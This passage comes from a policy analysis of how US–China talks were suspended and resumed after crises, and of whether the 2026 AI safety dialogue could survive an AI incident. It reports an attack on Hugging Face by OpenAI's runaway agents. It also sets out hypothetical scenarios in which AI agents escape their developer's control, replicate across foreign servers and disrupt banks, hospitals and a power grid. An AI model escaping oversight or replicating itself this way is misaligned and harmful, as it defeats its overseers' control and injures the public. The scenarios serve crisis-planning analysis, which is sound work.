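| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | China: senior military exchanges, arms control talks, human rights dialogue | About 8 months for military exchanges, 14 for arms control | US apology and compensation, and a trade deal |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | United States: most military contacts | About 20 months for senior defense talks | Chinese president's visit to Texas |
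| Taiwan arms sale, January 2010 | China: senior military exchanges | About 10 months | Plans for a Chinese state visit |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China: three sets of military talks and several kinds of civilian cooperation | 17 to 25 months for the military talks | Woodside summit |
| Balloon, February 2023 | United States: Blinken's trip to Beijing. China: calls between defense ministers | 4 months for the trip, 14 for the calls | Gradual diplomatic thaw, then the Woodside summit |
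| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | China: nuclear arms control talks | Still closed when Biden left office six months later | No reopening under Biden |

### The embassy bombing and the aircraft collision

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had mistaken the building for a military supply facility. Three days later China suspended senior military exchanges and the human rights dialogue, and postponed arms control talks. It demanded a public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the findings and severe punishment of those responsible, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*.

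The two governments had announced a presidential phone link a year earlier, but President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call. They spoke on 14 May. But some lower-level contact continued. A Chinese delegation that included military officers toured the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control.

China left trade off its list of suspensions, which the US trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, called "interesting and noteworthy" in the Los Angeles Times' *China Signals Willingness to Continue Trade Talks*. Beijing postponed negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization, but the two governments reached their agreement on Chinese membership that November.

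The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the building, but it never gave an explanation that Beijing accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions* reported that by April 2000 China had in effect stopped insisting on one as a condition for talks, although its spokesmen kept demanding it in public. A senior Chinese general had visited Washington in January. Formal arms control talks resumed in July, the first since November 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*. The two sides agreed on broad goals but differed sharply over Chinese missile assistance to Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Agree on Broad Goals but Few Specifics* (2000).

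On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had spent years getting to know Chinese commanders, but China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer his call.

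This time Washington restricted military contacts. The Pentagon drafted a complete suspension, but the White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved or refused each contact individually because "it really wasn't business as usual". The two militaries still held a special meeting in Guam that September on how to avoid another collision. Senior defense talks resumed in late 2002, after Jiang visited President George W. Bush in Texas. No US defense secretary went to China until October 2005.

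### Taiwan and the balloon

China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects whenever the United States sells the island weapons. After the Obama administration notified Congress of a sale in January 2010, Beijing suspended military exchanges, as it had after a similar sale in October 2008. The American commander for the Pacific still went to Beijing in May for a wider government dialogue, and in September China received a Pentagon official but insisted that the talks were only "working-level". Senior defense talks resumed in December. Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited in January 2011, partly because China wanted a better atmosphere for President Hu Jintao's coming state visit to Washington, according to Kan.

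Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China then canceled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defense policy and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on deporting illegal immigrants and on criminal cases, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China also suspended climate talks, which restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November.

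The military channels stayed shut until the presidents agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore them, and then reopened slowly. The two countries' top military officers held a video call on 21 December, and the defense policy talks took place on 8 and 9 January 2024, according to Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (2024). The maritime safety talks, which VOV World reported had last taken place in December 2021, resumed in Honolulu in April. The regional commanders did not speak until 9 September, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), almost ten months after Woodside.

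The balloon crisis came in the middle of this long closure. On 3 February 2023, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing hours before departure because a Chinese balloon was flying over the United States, according to DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023). An American fighter shot it down the next day. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defense ministers, but China declined, CNN (2023) reported. China's defense ministry said Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" (The Washington Times, 2023). Blinken made his trip in June, but the defense ministers held no substantive conversation until April 2024.

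In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, blamed arms sales to Taiwan for the decision to "hold off" on another round, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). The talks had consisted of one round in November 2023, the first in nearly five years, and the American who led it admitted it had brought little substantive progress.

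American officials had been complaining for weeks that China would not agree to a second round. In *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, Liang (2024) therefore describes Lin as confirming that refusal. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) suspects China had motives besides Taiwan and points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. Washington accused Beijing of following Russia's lead, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

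Nuclear weapons came up again when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press said the meeting could prove a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op" (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026).

### Does Beijing treat dialogue as a reward?

A common American view is that Beijing withholds dialogue to punish Washington, while Washington sees it as a safeguard that both sides need most when relations are bad. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, argued in 2011 that military contacts should be continuous and not used as a "reward or favor" or a punishment.

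The Chinese objection to a hotline, as Freeman and McFarland explain it, is that it would be like a seat belt for drivers who speed. American commanders who know they can phone Beijing after an accident may send ships and planes closer to China and take more risks there. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese leaders suspect a hotline would let Washington talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said in 2021 that the United States should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". But Chinese experts are divided, and some see value in military communication.

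China's choices after each crisis fit the penalty view fairly well. In 1999, 2010 and 2022 it cut military contacts, which American officials valued, and it never suspended trade negotiations for nearly as long. Critics in Washington have complained that American officials give the Chinese military something to take away by valuing the contacts so openly.

Washington has also cut off contacts as a penalty. It suspended military contacts for four years after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, restricted them after the collision in 2001 and called off Blinken's trip in 2023. It is also politically hard for an American president to send a delegation to Beijing while television shows a Chinese balloon over Montana.

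China's decision-making may explain the unanswered calls better than any wish to punish. Chinese officials seldom speak to a foreign government in a crisis until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. An official who answered earlier could face charges of foreign influence. Victor Cha, an American scholar and former official, says the impulse in the Chinese system is "to not be blamed", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. This explains a silence of hours or days, but not the 25 months without talks between regional commanders, which the leaders must have chosen.

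A 1999 study that Kan summarizes found that the two sides also differed on where to start. The Americans wanted to begin with small practical contacts and build up to strategic agreement, while the Chinese wanted agreement at the top first, with practical contacts to follow. This suggests that channels will reopen around presidential meetings, as they did in 2002, 2011 and 2023.

Beijing has also used a crisis line when it was afraid. In the fall of 2020, Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a military confrontation before the American election, and unofficial contacts passed their worries to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the defense phone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Beijing had no such fear during the 2023 balloon incident, and it refused the call.

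### How did the Lima statement survive the suspension?

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, four months after China suspended nuclear talks, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. They reached the agreement even though Washington had approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion, three weeks earlier.

Beijing agreed to the Lima statement, so it seems to have distinguished between kinds of nuclear diplomacy rather than withholding all of it as a penalty. Arms control talks would have brought repeated American questions about China's growing arsenal. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Tsinghua, says China prefers to build up its ability to retaliate and to keep a high level of secrecy. The Lima statement required no disclosure. Sullivan and other senior officials had also kept negotiating its wording, through a channel China had never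 closed.

A quarrel over Taiwan might not prevent another short statement of principle on AI. It would be more likely to stall a compute limit, because specialists would need months of meetings to settle what counts as a training run and how to inspect one, and China has suspended meetings of that sort.

### Is the 2026 dialogue any sturdier?

The AI talks continued through two disputes in 2026 that could have stopped them. Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September, 12 days after American security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

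The September meeting is the better evidence of resilience, because a similar accusation had ended similar talks before. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese military hackers, and China left the two governments' working group on cybersecurity. The 2026 accusation was milder, since it came in a technical advisory about companies and charged nobody with a crime. Still, China attended the meeting even though the accusation gave it an excuse to stay away.

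Washington had not seemed fully committed either. On 7 September a White House official denied that the government had any AI meeting planned for the middle of the month, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent met with He 13 days later.

Trade is much of the reason the talks continued. Xi was about to visit Washington, and looser chip controls were among his top requests, Roytburg reported. If He Lifeng had walked out over distillation, he would have endangered the visit and Xi's chance to make that request. Bessent and He also ran the tariff negotiations, so neither could easily break off one set of talks and continue the other.

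The same incentives applied in November. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) named a trade truce deadline, new export controls and Iran in its headline. In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to maintain a truce that expires in January and discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Analysts nonetheless called the improvement in relations fragile, citing the chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

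China's long suspensions of talks since 1999 have followed either the deaths of its citizens or American support for Taiwan. Disputes over distillation and chips are about money and technology, and the Geneva talks of 2024 went ahead with strict chip controls already in force. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, Xinhua reported.

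The two governments have therefore shown that their AI dialogue can survive an economic quarrel while both presidents want a trade deal. Nobody yet knows whether it could survive a large arms sale to Taiwan or the collapse of the truce. In 2022 China listed the individual meetings with the US that it was suspending, and it could easily add a separately named AI dialogue to a new list. But China may be reluctant to suspend the dialogue, because it uses it to show other countries that it takes AI safety seriously and would damage that image by leaving first.

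### What have AI incidents done for the talks so far?

Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding software flaws, was probably one reason the Trump administration became willing to talk. Officials became interested in a dialogue only after the company announced the model in the spring of 2026. But Trump was about to visit Beijing anyway, and an agreement to hold talks is easy to announce at a summit.

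Later that year, Mythos also led to a much less cooperative response. The administration pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported in July. Washington kept preparing for the September talks while it dealt with the suspected misuse.

The second important incident was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's runaway agents, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The presidents had already agreed to the dialogue in May, so the attack cannot have caused the talks, but it seems to have changed their agenda. By early September, according to Reuters, American officials wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. They had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Two weeks later Bessent proposed that the governments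 notify each other of incidents.

Amodei used the attack to argue for pacing and for coordination among the leading laboratories, and he told the UN Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone". Clément Delangue, whose company was attacked, instead became more worried about the concentration of AI in a few hands.

Neither incident moved Trump toward a limit. But the damage was modest, and people who expect an incident to change governments' minds usually mean a far worse one.

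### Would a serious incident bring a limit closer?

Freeman and McFarland mention an argument that only a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis could give Washington and Beijing communications as good as those Washington had with Moscow. The argument extends to compute limits. Many officials doubt that advanced AI is very dangerous, and a disaster would be more convincing than open letters. It would also give leaders political cover to restrain companies that they now want to see win. Campaigners and researchers already have a draft treaty and several designs for pacing that frightened officials could use.

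A disaster could even make a limit easier to enforce, by making cheating less attractive. With the illustrative values used earlier for verification (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for undetected cheating and 1 for detected cheating), inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a cheat. If an accident convinces a government that a secret frontier model could turn on its owner, undetected cheating might be worth only 4:

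p ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 33%

If its value fell below 3, the government would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

By the same calculation, an incident could make things worse, and its effect could depend more on what governments learn from it than on how much damage it does. If officials watched AI agents cripple a country's power grid and concluded that a secret model was a superb weapon, they would value undetected cheating more highly, and inspectors would need a much better chance of catching it.

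People who fear that an AI incident would make an agreement harder can point to the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus was an obvious danger to both countries, yet in 2020 their governments blamed each other, China expelled American journalists, and Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. The two militaries did set up a working group on crisis communications that year, but the pandemic didn't produce serious cooperation on preventing another one.

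Governments and companies would also be likely to keep an AI incident secret. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, a Chinese military doctor revealed to the outside world that China's leaders had hidden cases. A government that lost control of an AI system would have similar reasons to stay silent, and American companies would also have commercial reasons. The two countries can't draw the same lesson from an incident if neither knows what happened.

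An incident could also speed up military use of AI. Chinese military writing quoted by Pacific Forum advises commanders to "attach great importance to the use of military coercion methods" in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists often treat crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. After an AI attack, American commanders would likewise be tempted to use the most capable models to defend their networks and perhaps to retaliate.

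Freeman and McFarland call waiting for a crisis to force cooperation "a gamble neither side can afford to take". Their objection is strongest for AI, because the first incident large enough to change minds might be too large to contain. It doesn't address how governments would respond to a smaller incident, which would depend heavily on who they thought was responsible.

### An accident that harms both countries

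Suppose an American company loses control of a group of AI agents during a test. The agents copy themselves to rented servers in several countries, including China, and disrupt bank payments and hospital records in the US and China for three days. The company tells the US government what has happened. US–Soviet history suggests considering whether both sides see a shared danger, what talks are already under way, what each leader has at stake and what outsiders could monitor.

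An AI incident would endanger both countries, but Beijing would have to believe it was an accident. In 1999 many Chinese people thought the United States had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on purpose, and their government rejected the American investigation. The AI company's records would be better evidence than an apology, although they might reveal how its models work. Chinese officials would probably find it most convincing if their own laboratories found the same behavior in Chinese models.

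The existing dialogue would let American and Chinese officials meet quickly, but they would have little to sign. Unlike the test-ban negotiators of 1963, they would have no known official drafts to build on. They could agree much sooner to report accidents or to test agents in isolation before release. They might also halt one kind of training while specialists worked on a longer agreement.

Trump would face voters whose bank payments had failed, and he might want any new rule to bind China too, rather than only American companies. Xi's position would be more awkward. He could support a joint limit to slow American laboratories, or he could blame an American company for the disaster and argue that only American companies needed restraining. That argument would suit Chinese developers better, but it would probably end the negotiation.

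A limit on the largest data centers would be the easiest to monitor, but it might not address the accident. The agents in this example ran on ordinary rented servers, and their developer might have trained them within any limit the two governments would accept. A limit on new training would mainly protect against more capable successors.

In the first hours, American officials could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that the agents came from a company and not from the US military. They could also send technical signs that Chinese engineers could use to recognize the agents, and ask Chinese cloud companies to shut down particular servers. The Chinese side could report where it had found copies and whether the shutdown had worked.

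Speed would be essential. If each copy made one more every hour, one copy would become about 4,100 during a 12-hour delay like the one Prueher faced in 2001. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-based line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese engineer could then confirm the warning and start work before the leadership decided on a political response. This would help only if both governments had authorized technical staff in advance to act on an alert.

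### An attack that one country blames on the other

Suppose that during a dispute over Taiwan, AI agents shut down part of California's electricity grid. Investigators find that the agents use a Chinese open-weight model. Senators accuse Beijing, and the Chinese government replies that anyone could have downloaded the model. It may be telling the truth, but nobody can prove this for weeks.

Americans would fear China and Chinese leaders would fear American retaliation, so even intense fear might not give the two governments a common problem. The situation would resemble the Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983 more than the Cuban missile crisis. It would also add to a dispute over Taiwan, the kind of dispute that has repeatedly led China to suspend talks.

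The AI dialogue would probably be one of the talks suspended. Congress would demand that Washington stop meeting the suspected attacker, and Beijing might leave first to protest the accusation. Judging by breaks in talks since 1999, this one could last from several months to two years. Negotiators might preserve their earlier work and return to it later, as the test-ban negotiators did after the Berlin crisis, but the AI dialogue has produced little so far.

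Neither leader could easily offer restraint. An American president who proposed a compute limit that week would seem to be rewarding an attack, and a Chinese leader who accepted the limit would seem to be admitting guilt. Both would also have reason to give their armed forces more computing power, because the attack would have shown what that power could make possible.

Better satellite pictures could show how many large data centers China had, but not who gave the agents their orders, so they would not settle the dispute. American officials might conclude that they needed inspectors inside Chinese computing sites before they could trust any agreement. Beijing would be unlikely to admit inspectors while it feared an American strike on the same sites.

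The incident channel would have a smaller but possibly more important task here. Washington could ask "Is this yours?", and Beijing could deny it and offer supporting evidence, such as records showing who had rented the servers. Washington could also say what it was not planning to do, as Milley did in 2020. His call succeeded because Chinese officials feared an attack and wanted to know American intentions, and they would have the same motive in this case. But their refusal of the 2023 call suggests that they might not answer if they thought Washington only wanted to lecture them.

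A channel is more likely to survive such a crisis if neither government gains anything by closing it. Freeman and McFarland recommend quiet, low-profile contacts, and note that the two countries held regular talks from the 1950s until 1971 despite having no diplomatic relations. They also want unofficial groups to carry messages, as one did in 2020. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for regular talks before any emergency. Technical staff who exchange routine test messages every week would be less visible than a Treasury secretary, and cutting them off would send a weaker signal.

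Relations might improve again afterwards. China has often negotiated new crisis arrangements once tensions eased. Talks on the presidential phone link began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the two militaries agreed on rules for notifying each other of major activities in the same year as the hacking indictments. A year or two after an AI attack, the governments could well have a better incident channel than the one agreed in September 2026, but both militaries would also have put more AI into their weapons and networks by then.
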